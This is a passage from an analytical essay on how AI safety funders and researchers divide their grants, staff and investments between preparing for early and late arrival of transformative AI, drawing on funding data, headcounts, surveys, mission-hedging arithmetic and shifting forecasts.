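The argument is strongest if AI arrives in the early 2030s, when an organisation that starts now and can handle a large budget by 2029 would be most valuable. If AI arrives in 2027, an organisation that gets its first $25,000 this winter will hardly have grown before it is too late. If AI arrives in 2045, the sector could probably recover from a slow start, and some of the early money would be wasted.

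The fund expects most of its grants to be below $150,000 and most to achieve little, with a few big successes making up for the rest. Anyone can apply at any time, because EA Funds expects many of the best grants to be for projects it would not have known to ask for. This suits slow and unusual ideas better than a search for founders to fill gaps the funder has already chosen would. But the fund has about $1 million in seed money, roughly a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year.

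Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same algorithm as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its first round is expected to give away $15–25 million, with donors including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures. Parikh says each donor chooses which evaluators to rely on and in what proportion. A donor could therefore hedge by relying 70% on an evaluator who is preparing for transformative AI in 2028 and 30% on one who is preparing for it in 2045, without judging any project personally. Parikh does not mention a donor doing so.

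### Longview Philanthropy

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed more than $50 million in 2025 and supported over 50 projects. It divides its AI staff by subject. According to its staff page, one person leads on preventing the theft and sabotage of AI systems and another on technical work. Freitas-Groff, the economist who studied how long policies last, covers digital minds, AI governance in middle powers, and making the future better after transformative AI. His subjects seem most useful if transformative AI arrives late, or in the years after an early arrival, but he may make urgent grants within them.

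Longview also looks for projects that the largest donors are unlikely to fund in full. This could produce an unintended hedge, because if Coefficient Giving moved heavily towards early arrival, the gaps would increasingly be in work for later dates. But projects can also lack money for reasons unrelated to arrival dates. Longview's main example of an underfunded priority in 2025 is US policy advocacy, which is useful on most timelines.

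Its public fund is small. It raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. These supported both quick and slow work, including tests of what AI systems can do, programmes that bring skilled people into government, and discussions between the United States and China about AI and arms control. Much more money goes through private funds. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in roughly its first nine months, but Longview shows the full report only to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. It keeps such reports private so that it can support riskier or confidential projects. Any breakdown by arrival date in these reports is therefore not public.

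Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund, which supports research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, has led to a dispute about whether near-term work prepares for the distant future. The fund's manager wants it to improve the long-term future and thinks broad research and field-building are among the best ways to do so. A commenter on Longview's statement feared that field-building would mostly recruit people interested in the welfare of current AI systems, and doubted that the manager could later steer them towards the question the commenter thought important, which is what kinds of minds will fill the far future. Someone replied that the outcome will largely depend on a political decision, and that the best preparation is to build a community with a good reputation, a clearer idea of what to aim for, and the trust of people with a stake in the decision.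 Building such a community takes time, so the argument is considerably stronger if the decision comes late.

### Slow projects that funders decline

Some funders apparently reject slow projects because of AI timelines. An advocate of reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to choose or change the genes of future children, says funders have given this reason several times. The advocate hopes that more intelligent people could solve safety problems that today's researchers have been unable to solve, but few AI safety projects take longer to produce results.

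The advocate objects that "too soon" should be stated as a probability. Suppose the research is worthless if AI arrives within 20 years and keeps its full value otherwise. A funder who sees a 90% chance of arrival within 20 years should count 10% of that value, while one who sees a 40% chance should count 60%. Even the first funder should pay for the research if its full value is more than ten times that of the best alternative.

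This account of private conversations comes from one advocate who wants funders to support the work, and it doesn't name the funders. They may also have had other doubts. People who discussed the idea with the advocate pointed out that more intelligent humans might build dangerous AI faster, in which case the project could do harm on any timeline.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes a similar experience. The commenter felt qualified to assess grants for increasing human intelligence and asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying to Coefficient Giving, but got no reply. Silence from a few busy people is weak evidence, and the two accounts may not be independent because few people work in this area. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's new round shows that at least one funder will pay for work on increasing human intelligence, though $2–4 million is a small sum in biotechnology.

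### Why a published split would be hard to read

Coefficient Giving has at least considered measuring its own balance. The November 2025 advertisement for a chief of staff listed, as an example task, writing a memo on how much of the division's work was betting on short timelines and what it could do "to move in either direction". The memo may never be written, but the example suggests that Coefficient Giving did not have a settled answer at the time. The 2024 internal survey behind Levin's multipliers can't provide one, because it collected opinions, not grant totals.

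A single percentage could easily mislead. A funder might spend 30% of its money on work that helps only if AI arrives early, 10% on work that helps only if it arrives late, and 60% on work that helps in both cases. It could then truthfully say that 90% of its money helps with early arrival, or that 70% helps with late arrival. A small donor who wanted to fill a funding gap would need to know all three shares.

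Coefficient Giving also spends staff time, not only money. According to its spring advertisement, each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and Muehlhauser says that when the organisation hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. If so, an employee who spends a year starting a $2 million emergency project also delays about $10 million of other grants. Creating new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing old grants, so a split in dollars would probably understate how much attention early arrival receives.

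One commenter doubted that staff time could be so scarce. They could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that some groups are deliberately seeking money from other funders, some have plans that would do some good but not enough to meet his organisation's standard, and some are waiting for staff to look at their renewal. He also thought most of his team's new staff time would go into strategy and the search for founders, which takes much longer than choosing among applications.

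## Is the field too concentrated on early arrival?

Ord thinks the field may be too concentrated on early arrival. In January 2026, in an online thread called *Propose a debate topic*, he suggested the motion "EAs [effective altruists] aren't giving enough weight to longer AI timelines". Someone replied that the community's median forecast seemed about right. Ord answered that even if the median was correct, people were doing too little work aimed at the half of cases in which AI arrives after it.

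In his March essay he went further, writing that people working on the AI transition already hedge strongly against early arrival and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He also thought they probably underrate projects that need five or more years. His main evidence was that he saw many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He said he was unsure, because the full portfolio of work is hard to know.

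Dickens reached the opposite conclusion in a review commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away. Dickens himself writes that the large majority of it works best with two decades or more. He gives transformative AI a 25–75% chance of arriving within five years, and thinks work that can be done quickly would be neglected even if the chance were only 10%.

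Neither version rests on a count. The review identifies 77 organisations but does not sort their work by arrival date, and Dickens says he made no serious attempt to measure even the split between research and advocacy. He argues instead that most of the field does research, which does best when there is plenty of time. He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. This suggests that advocates are scarce, but it doesn't show that the researchers need 15 years. Some research has effects sooner, such as METR's estimate of AI progress at Anthropic, which helped to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts this autumn.

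Dickens has stronger evidence about animals, because there he looked at actual proposals. He found that plans to make advanced AI go well for animals almost always depend on late arrival, for example because they try to make society care more about animals. But Rethink Priorities estimates that this area receives less than 5% of AI safety resources, so his finding is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

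A commenter on Ord's essay extended the complaint to research on any problem other than alignment, such as the welfare of digital minds or the risk that humanity makes a grave moral mistake. The commenter had seen almost no reports in which researchers asked how anyone would solve these problems if AI came soon, and concluded that the researchers were assuming late arrival.

Dickens makes the same argument as a dilemma. If advanced AI can help solve these problems, there is little benefit in working on them now, and if it can't, there is too little time. The one way out he sees is for AI to arrive late enough for the work to succeed but too soon for people to put off starting. He considers this unlikely because it is "rather specific", but it sounds much like middle arrival, where the Metaculus forecasters' central date falls. The assumption of late arrival is sometimes explicit. In their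 Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor plan much of this work around 2045.

In Multiplier, Levin doubts that the field is far from the split his weights imply. This puts him between the two camps, but he offers no count either.

Some people would defend concentrating on early arrival even if a count confirmed that the field does so. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* wished that effective altruism were big enough to hedge more, but thought a movement with a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year could reasonably bet them on one very important possibility. The comment was about AI as a whole, but the same reasoning applies to early arrival, since a small budget often does best when it is focused on a single period. The argument is less persuasive now that Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants alone exceed that sum.

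### What each side counts

Part of the disagreement comes from where people put the boundary between urgent and slow work. A programme that matures in 2034 is slow by Ord's five-year standard, but it would finish long before the dates that Dickens thinks most current work suits. The field could therefore have too few slow projects for Ord and too few urgent ones for Dickens if most of its effort goes to research that takes three or four years.

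They also look at different things. Ord's impression comes from public appeals. In another online discussion, one participant agreed that public coverage leans towards very short timelines, but defended this by arguing that early arrival is the case that requires action now. Someone replied that forecasts of early arrival also spread more easily for reasons unrelated to strategy, so the attention they get is unlikely to be the right amount. In any case, appeals are a poor guide to spending, because an essay about AI arriving in 2028 can reach thousands of readers at almost no cost, while a training institute can spend millions without making a public appeal.

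Other possible measures are funders' stated motives, the amount of money, the number of people, and the date when the work becomes useful. Two of these measures can disagree even when both are accurate. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events in the field's history from 2005 to June 2026, suggests that money and research attention rarely coincide, and that one often follows the other by years. If the same is true of work on different arrival dates, researchers could have turned in 2025 towards work on early arrival while grant totals still reflected older priorities.

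### How one grant can be early or late

Suppose a funder pays a four-person team $3 million for interpretability research from January 2027 to December 2029. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The team expects to release a tool for current models in 2028 and hopes to have a method that also works on other kinds of AI by about 2033.

| Measure | What someone would record | Period |
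|---|---|---|
| Public appeals | The team's announcement warns that AI may arrive by 2029 | Early |
| Stated motive | The funder says that understanding models will help on any date | All |
| Money | The team will have spent all $3 million by the end of 2029 | Early |
| People | The four staff are researchers, and Dickens associates research with long timelines | Late |
| Payoff | The tool is due in 2028 and the method in about 2033 | Early and middle |

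The last row is the most relevant to hedging and the hardest to fill in. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that slow research can be useful even if AI arrives early, because people can hand unfinished work to AI systems as soon as those systems are capable researchers. If that happened in 2028, the general method might be ready years ahead of schedule, and the whole grant would count as preparation for early arrival.

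A critic of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. On that guess, a project worth 100 units if AI arrives late is worth 10 if it arrives early, and dividing its grant in proportion would count about 9% toward early arrival. Another commenter pointed out that research meant for AI to finish in a couple of years calls for somewhat different priorities from research that people will finish themselves. A team preparing work for AI might, for instance, spend more time stating open problems clearly and developing ways to check the answers. Two interpretability grants with the same budget could therefore count toward different arrival periods.

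### What staff counts show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed public headcount, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It does not mention arrival dates, but it classifies each organisation by type of work. Adding up the technical staff by type gives a rough test of the two diagnoses.

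| Type of technical work | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, controlling or securing AI models, and the safety of language models | 218 | 36% |
| Miscellaneous | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Theory that does not depend on today's designs | 14 | 2% |
| Everything else | 60 | 10% |

The work in the first row mostly concerns systems like today's, so it is hard to see why it would be most useful in the 2040s. At most 64% of technical staff could therefore belong to the "large majority" that Dickens describes, and only if everyone in the other rows is doing work that needs decades. Testing organisations will outlast today's tests, as he could reply, but that makes them useful across many arrival dates, not mainly late ones.

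The small number of people working on theory, 14, gives Ord's view some support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears in the data as a ten-person theory group that ended in 2024 and a five-person advocacy group that began the same year, a shift from slow research to the kind of work Dickens wants. However, theory is only one kind of slow work. The miscellaneous row includes organisations that train researchers, and training can be among the slowest investments.

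The non-technical list has 161 people at organisations labelled as research, 79 at those labelled as advocacy and 223 at those labelled as governance. Researchers outnumber advocates by two to one, or by almost five to one if the governance staff count as researchers. This fits Dickens's view that advocacy is neglected. It is weaker evidence about which arrival dates the field is preparing for, because officials can sometimes act within months, and the governance group includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 25 at the UK AI Security Institute. Advocacy can also be slow, for example when it involves building a mass movement.

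All these figures depend heavily on who counts as safety staff. The author made intuitive estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and included only teams working full-time on safety. The count lists 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the author had repeatedly raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true number today might be 50–100% higher. The author thought the revisions might instead reflect a longer list of organisations and a change of method.

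The biggest gap in the table is staff at the AI companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Most of them work on teams that turn a trained model into a finished product. If all 500 count and none of them is already in the table, the share working on systems like today's rises from 36% to about 65%. That would make Ord's suspicion look much stronger, although the companies would employ most of these people even if nobody there had an opinion about arrival dates.

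Others use a much stricter definition. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

A plain headcount also counts a famous researcher and a new graduate equally. *Have we already lost?* (2026) says that Anthropic now employs a majority of AI safety talent when people are weighted by skill. In the 2025 headcount, Anthropic has 40 of the 604 technical staff, or 7%. The majority claim is one writer's judgement, and the 7% figure is certainly too low for 2026. But if the majority claim is even roughly right, the field's split between work for early and later arrival depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff are doing, and on whether Anthropic will still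 be in the lead when transformative AI arrives.

### What surveys and fellowship numbers show

Surveys record what people believe and want, which may differ from what they work on. In February 2026, 59 people answered questions about AI dates and priorities before attending a summit for leaders in existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival. The median respondent expected an even chance by 2033 of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and only 22% of respondents thought such AI was at least as likely as not by 2030.

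These are mostly forecasts of middle arrival. So if the respondents' organisations are betting on early arrival, their leaders' median dates don't explain why, though a belief that work aimed at early arrival has higher leverage might. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the question had excluded manual jobs, and one said their date would have been one to three years earlier. The survey also took place well before the November forecasts.

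When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, respondents put advocacy and policy near the top. Technical safety research came tenth of 14, with 15% choosing it. This matches Dickens's priorities, but respondents may not share his reasons, since they may favour advocacy simply because so few people do it. Expected dates did matter to one answer, on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Respondents who expected this AI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into prevention, while those who expected it later leaned fairly strongly towards putting in fewer.

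A critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and circulated memos that promoted some of the popular answers. One organiser agreed that this had some effect but thought it was smaller than the critic implied. The critic also found the question about resources ambiguous, because some respondents may have wanted every area to grow while others imagined dividing a fixed total. Under either reading, the answers don't measure how the field divides its effort now.

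*Expert Survey* covers research in much finer detail, with 53 experts rating the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security. The experts gave good ratings to early warning and monitoring of AI risks and to tests for specific dangerous abilities. The ratings would be more useful here if the experts had given separate ones for early, middle and late arrival, because an area can be tractable over ten years but not over two.

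Any count of the field goes out of date quickly. A writer who reviewed the public evidence on hiring in April 2026 reported that 2,000–2,500 people should finish AI safety research fellowships that year, about twice the field's 2025 headcount. If a quarter of them stayed, the field would grow by roughly half.

It is much less clear what these people are preparing for. MATS (2026) has moved to three fellowships a year. A fellow who started its ten-week autumn fellowship in September could be doing urgent work by January, and could also be running a government agency in 2040. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces more than 600 former fellows through LinkedIn, using AI tools and personal judgement to decide whether each one works in AI safety. Whether they work in the field is much easier to determine than when their work will matter, but the answers are still uncertain. *Do AI safety talent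 programmes work?* notes that several organisations publish contradictory placement figures.

Grant databases, by contrast, give exact amounts but rarely show which arrival date a grant is meant for.

### An audit of the field

Delaney remarked in 2026 that it could be interesting to analyse how much of the field's effort goes to each timeline, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis by early December. The reader who suggested rating each type of work by arrival period also noted that the ratings could expose work that has high leverage but currently receives little effort. Finding those gaps requires knowing how much effort each type of work receives.

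An auditor would first have to decide who belongs to the field, and should probably report results with and without the companies' product-training teams. Rating every project would take too long, but a random sample of 200, drawn so that a project with twice the budget is twice as likely to appear, would estimate the share of spending in any category to within about seven percentage points. Arb Research's list would be a good starting point for technical work because it describes, for many research programmes, how each is supposed to reduce risk. The auditor would have to add policy, standards and secure data centres, which Arb Research left out.

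For each project, the auditor would record the cost, the amount of experienced staff time and the date of the first expected effect. Two raters with very different forecasts would then estimate how much good the project would do if AI arrived in each period. They should work separately, without seeing what the team or its funder has said about timelines, so that an urgent announcement doesn't influence their ratings. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry. At that pace, two raters would need 800 hours between them for 200 projects, or about 20 weeks of full-time work in total. If the raters often disagreed, that would be a larger source of error than the sampling.

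The results should separate projects that help only if transformative AI arrives early, projects that help only if it arrives late, and projects that help either way. Ord would have a strong case that the field is too concentrated on early arrival if hardly any money went to projects that first produce benefits after five years. Dickens would have a strong case that it is too concentrated on late arrival if few projects could achieve anything by 2029.

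Measuring how the field splits its work isn't enough to show that it is too concentrated, because the right split depends on leverage and on how fast returns diminish. The auditor could get closer by comparing the weakest projects that funders recently supported with the best ones they rejected. Ord would be right if rejected ten-year projects looked better than the weakest funded urgent ones under a wide range of weights. Dickens would be right if rejected advocacy campaigns looked better than the weakest funded research grants, and it is quite possible that both are right. Funders keep rejected applications private, so they would have to share them with the auditor or make the comparison themselves.

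## Can a funder's investments hedge against arrival dates?

A funder that gives its money away over several years has to keep the unspent money somewhere, and some investments will do far better if transformative AI arrives early than late. *Mission-correlated investing* defines the term as holding assets that produce more money in worlds where money does more good.

The idea comes from the economics of endowments. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, asked whether a foundation should own shares in a company whose activities it opposes. Some foundations refuse to hold such shares, while others ignore the question and seek the best return. Roth Tran proposed a third policy, "mission hedging", in which the foundation buys more of the shares than an ordinary investor would. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could own extra tobacco shares. If smoking rises,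 the shares gain value, so the foundation has more money when there is more smoking to fight.

The extra shares help only if a dollar does more good when there is more harm to reduce. This can happen when each further unit of harm is worse than the last, as when a species loses the final piece of its habitat. It can also happen when a programme removes a fixed proportion of the harm. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a certain percentage of smokers to quit helps more people, at the same cost, if more people smoke. Roth Tran found that foundations do not generally hedge in this way, and thought each case needed its own assessment.

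Effective altruists soon applied the idea to AI, replacing tobacco shares with shares in AI companies. *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* named AI safety as one of the most promising uses. But the analogy holds only if a dollar spent on AI safety does more good when transformative AI arrives early.

### A worked example

Suppose AI shares return 3 times the stake if AI arrives early and 0.8 times if it arrives late, while an index fund, which holds shares across the whole market, returns 1.2 times in both cases. Suppose also that early arrival has a probability of 0.3. The table shows the expected good from each dollar invested, where 1 is the good a dollar does if AI arrives late.

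| Good done by a dollar if AI arrives early | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 1.56 |

In the middle row, the shares are worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.46. In the top row, the early-arrival term halves and the shares lose their advantage. They break even when an early dollar does about 52% as much good as a late one.

The shares do better in the middle row because they have a higher average return, which would attract even an investor with no interest in AI safety, so this is not really a hedge. To isolate the effect of hedging, suppose the shares return only 2.13 if AI arrives early, so that their average return matches the index fund's 1.2. They are then better than the index fund only if an early dollar does more good than a late one. If it does twice as much, the shares are worth 1.84 and the index fund 1.56. If it does half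 as much, the shares are worth 0.88 and the index fund 1.02.

*When to diversify?* separates the two effects with a general formula. The expected good from an investment is its average return multiplied by the average good a dollar does, plus the covariance between the return and the good a dollar does. This covariance is positive if the investment tends to pay well when money is most useful. In the top row of the table, the higher average return of AI shares adds 0.22 compared with the index fund, but their covariance is −0.23 because they pay best when money is least useful.

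The index fund in the example is also simpler than a real one. According to *Investing in light of AI risk*, AI developers and related hardware and infrastructure companies make up nearly 30% of one fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those holdings had the same returns as the example's AI shares and the rest returned 1.2, the fund would return 1.74 under early arrival and 1.08 under late arrival. A funder that buys an ordinary index fund is therefore already making a smaller version of the same bet.

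### How much good can an early dollar do?

In a Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor doubt that AI safety donors could spend most of their money well if AI research became automated by the end of 2027. They add that investments in today's leading AI companies are most valuable in that scenario, since a slump or a stronger rival could reduce their value later. AI shares may therefore return the most when donors would find the money hardest to use.

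Suppose a funder has $100 million to invest and, if AI arrived early, could spend at most $100 million effectively before then. Up to that limit, a dollar does the same amount of good whether AI arrives early or late. AI shares would grow to $300 million under early arrival, but two-thirds of that would be useless. On average, the funder could put $86 million to good use by buying the shares and $114 million by buying the index fund. The shares would be better only if the funder could spend more than about $213 million effectively under early arrival.

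This limit depends largely on staff and preparation time. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing stopping it from increasing its impact. Even cash transfers need preparation. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households money with no conditions, raised investment this year for a larger supply of mobile phones because recipients need them (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A new AI safety laboratory would need far more preparation.

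Coefficient Giving is trying to raise the limit by looking for projects that could absorb billions. In its June advertisement for researchers, it warned that if AI comes soon, donors might use vast resources much less effectively than they could have, or not at all. It wants to know, among other things, what philanthropists could usefully fund three to six months before AI transforms the world. Computing power is an obvious candidate, because by then AI systems could do much of the research. But AI companies might have little to spare for outsiders in those months, so a nonprofit that had already signed a contract for computing power might be better off than one that held valuable shares and still had to find someone to sell it computing power.

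The timing of the gains matters too. If AI shares triple in 2027 and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, a funder has at least two years to hire people and start projects. If the shares rise only when a company announces that it has automated its research, the funder may have a few months.

A donor who is pessimistic about the outcome if AI arrives early may have reason to do the opposite of mission hedging. Dickens points out in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* that if making AI safe takes a fixed amount of research, faster progress may make researchers less likely to finish in time. An extra dollar could then do less good if AI arrives early, and the donor should prefer assets that do well when AI progress is slow, so that more money is available when it is more likely to help.

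### Do AI shares rise when AI speeds up?

The example assumes that AI shares do well if AI arrives early. In 2022, Dickens looked for evidence of such a link. Across 66 industries from 1973 to 2013, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After he subtracted the movements of the whole market, it fell to 0.04. He also found a correlation of 0.17 between semiconductor shares and AI systems' scores on standard tests, barely above the 0.15 for the S&P 500. He doubted that even a carefully chosen set of shares could have a correlation above 0.5.

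Dickens then compared a hedge with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. The diversified portfolio usually won because its higher expected return outweighed the hedge's better timing. He contrasted AI safety donors with a bakery that spends 90% of its revenue on wheat. A 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out nearly half of the bakery's profit, so it badly needs a hedge. When AI progress is 5% faster than expected, the value of a dollar to a safety donor changes much less. Dickens was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not move further into mission hedging. For investors who cannot borrow, however, he found the hedge looked better under most reasonable assumptions.

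His AI data end in 2021, before the current boom. The link between AI progress and AI companies' financial success looks stronger now. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Revenue growth does not guarantee a good return, because buyers have already paid for the growth they expect. Anthropic listed its shares in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, so tripling an investment made at that price would require a value of about $4.5 trillion. A funder that expects AI no sooner than other investors do has little reason to count on a higher average return. AI shares might also fall just when safety work was most needed, if governments responded to early arrival by halting frontier development or taking over the leading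 companies.

### Donors already own AI shares

Much of the money that may go to AI safety already depends on the value of AI companies. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. A month earlier, Sataua valued it at about $79 billion at the price in the latest private funding round. The recipients are still uncertain, and Anthropic describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. But many of its founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), so AI safety will probably receive some of the money.

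The field's largest existing donor has a similar exposure. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake, which would now be worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman would not name it. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* quotes Coefficient Giving as saying that much of its expected future funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which the post takes to mean AI wealth.

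Anthropic has designed a charitable holding that can grow faster than the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the full amount, the fund's holding would more than double, from 5% of the company's original value to the equivalent of 10.5%. Anthropic has not reserved the money for AI safety. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

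These figures suggest that AI safety donors hold a large share of their total wealth in AI companies, though none of the figures measures that share directly. This matters when a donor chooses investments, because a dollar does less good when other donors have more money. Suppose all the other donors hold AI shares, so that their money triples if AI arrives early and shrinks to 0.8 of its current value if AI arrives late. With logarithmic returns to spending and no other difference between the two cases, an early dollar does only 27% as much good as a late one. A small donor should then buy the index fund. To justify AI shares, an early dollar would have to be about twice as useful for some other reason, such as a greater danger of takeover.

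*When to diversify?* reaches the same conclusion from a similar argument and advises most donors to hold assets as unrelated as possible to other donors' assets. It appeared shortly after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of effective altruism. It still considers a holding of about 20% in AI shares plausible for a donor focused only on AI risk, though it warns against taking its numbers literally.

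Funders are therefore probably neglecting to hedge their investments against late arrival. If AI disappoints investors for several years, donors' fortunes will fall, and slow projects will lose funding just when they have more time to produce results. A funder that wants to support a community of safety researchers in China until 2040 could keep the money for it in government bonds or in companies that have little to do with AI. The funder would give up some gains if AI arrived early, but the field would probably then have more money than it could use.

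### Conflicts of interest and shares that donors cannot sell

Owning AI shares can also distort a funder's judgement. A funder whose budget rises with Anthropic's share price has a financial reason not to fund a campaign to slow AI development, even if nobody on its staff profits personally. Moskovitz told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic and its rivals should stop racing. Moving the stake into a nonprofit keeps the couple from profiting personally, but any grantmaker who depends on that nonprofit still has a conflict of interest unless the nonprofit sells the shares.

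Another objection is that investors help the companies they are worried about. Buying shares in a large listed company probably helps it only a little, because the money goes to the previous owner. *When to diversify?* cites an estimate that each extra dollar invested in an average listed American company increases the company's size by about three cents, and predicts a smaller increase for the largest companies. But people who buy new shares give the company money to spend. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its listing and can use that money to develop AI faster. The objection is therefore much stronger against investing in a private funding round or a new listing than against buying shares later on the stock exchange.

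Some donors could not use their gains in time even if they had good projects to fund. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, these employees may have only months to turn their shares into useful work. The founders do not need to keep most of their shares to stay in control. According to Sataua, the seven founders together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and each has a say in how to cast it as long as they hold at least 2% of the shares they had at the listing. They could give the rest to charities that sell them and buy other investments, although sales on that scale would take time and might lower the price.

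## How should the split change as time passes?

A funder who chooses the right split in December 2026 will probably need to change it by December 2028, because some possible arrival dates will have passed and new evidence will have changed the probabilities of the rest.

### When a date passes

Suppose a funder gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 or 2028, and it doesn't arrive. The remaining probabilities, which added up to 80%, must now add up to 100%, so the funder divides each by 0.8, which raises it by a quarter. The funder makes this adjustment before considering any evidence about the pace of progress.

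In the last two columns below, the funder also takes into account the pace of AI progress it has seen. In one column, progress was slow, which the funder judges half as likely if transformative AI will arrive in 2029–2031 as if it will arrive later. In the other, progress was fast, which it judges twice as likely if AI will arrive in 2029–2031 as if it will arrive later.

| Arrival | December 2026 | End of 2028, no other evidence | After slow progress | After fast progress |
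|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 25% | 14% | 40% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 31% | 36% | 25% |
| After 2036 | 35% | 44% | 50% | 35% |

Two years passing without transformative AI doesn't by itself justify a big shift towards work that assumes late arrival, because in 2028 "within three years" means 2029–2031. If a 2026 forecast gave a 30% chance of arrival in 2027–2029 and a 20% chance in 2029–2031, with 10% on 2029 itself, then the chance of arrival within three years falls only from 30% to 25% by the end of 2028 (20% out of the remaining 80%). Evidence about the pace of AI progress matters much more, and can make early arrival more likely than it seemed in 2026.

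The funder may also become less certain about when transformative AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, narrow its forecasts. But if AI starts to look further away, the probability may spread over more years. Slow AI progress in 2027 could therefore be a reason to fund work for a wider range of arrival dates, not just later ones.

### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

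Forecast arrival dates moved later through most of 2025. The table shows two forecasters' median dates for AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost all intellectual work. The dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
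| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of this movement came from the forecasters' methods. Lifland changed his forecast in July partly in response to corrections to the group's own model. Progress had also been less dramatic than some people thought possible. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. But there had been none of the very large jumps for which he had seen reasonably good arguments.

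Forecasts began moving earlier in 2026, reversing the previous trend. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. In April they moved their dates for automated coding earlier by more than a year, and in July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

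Forecasters did not all change their timelines in the same way. In February, Thomas Kwa described a simpler model in METR's *Notes* that predicted 99% automation of AI research around 2032. A forecaster commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update moved his forecast slightly later after examining his own numbers, and admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

A funder that planned around Kokotajlo's median forecast would have delayed its target date by about three and a half years during 2025, then started moving it earlier within months.

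### What the fall in pretraining loss implies

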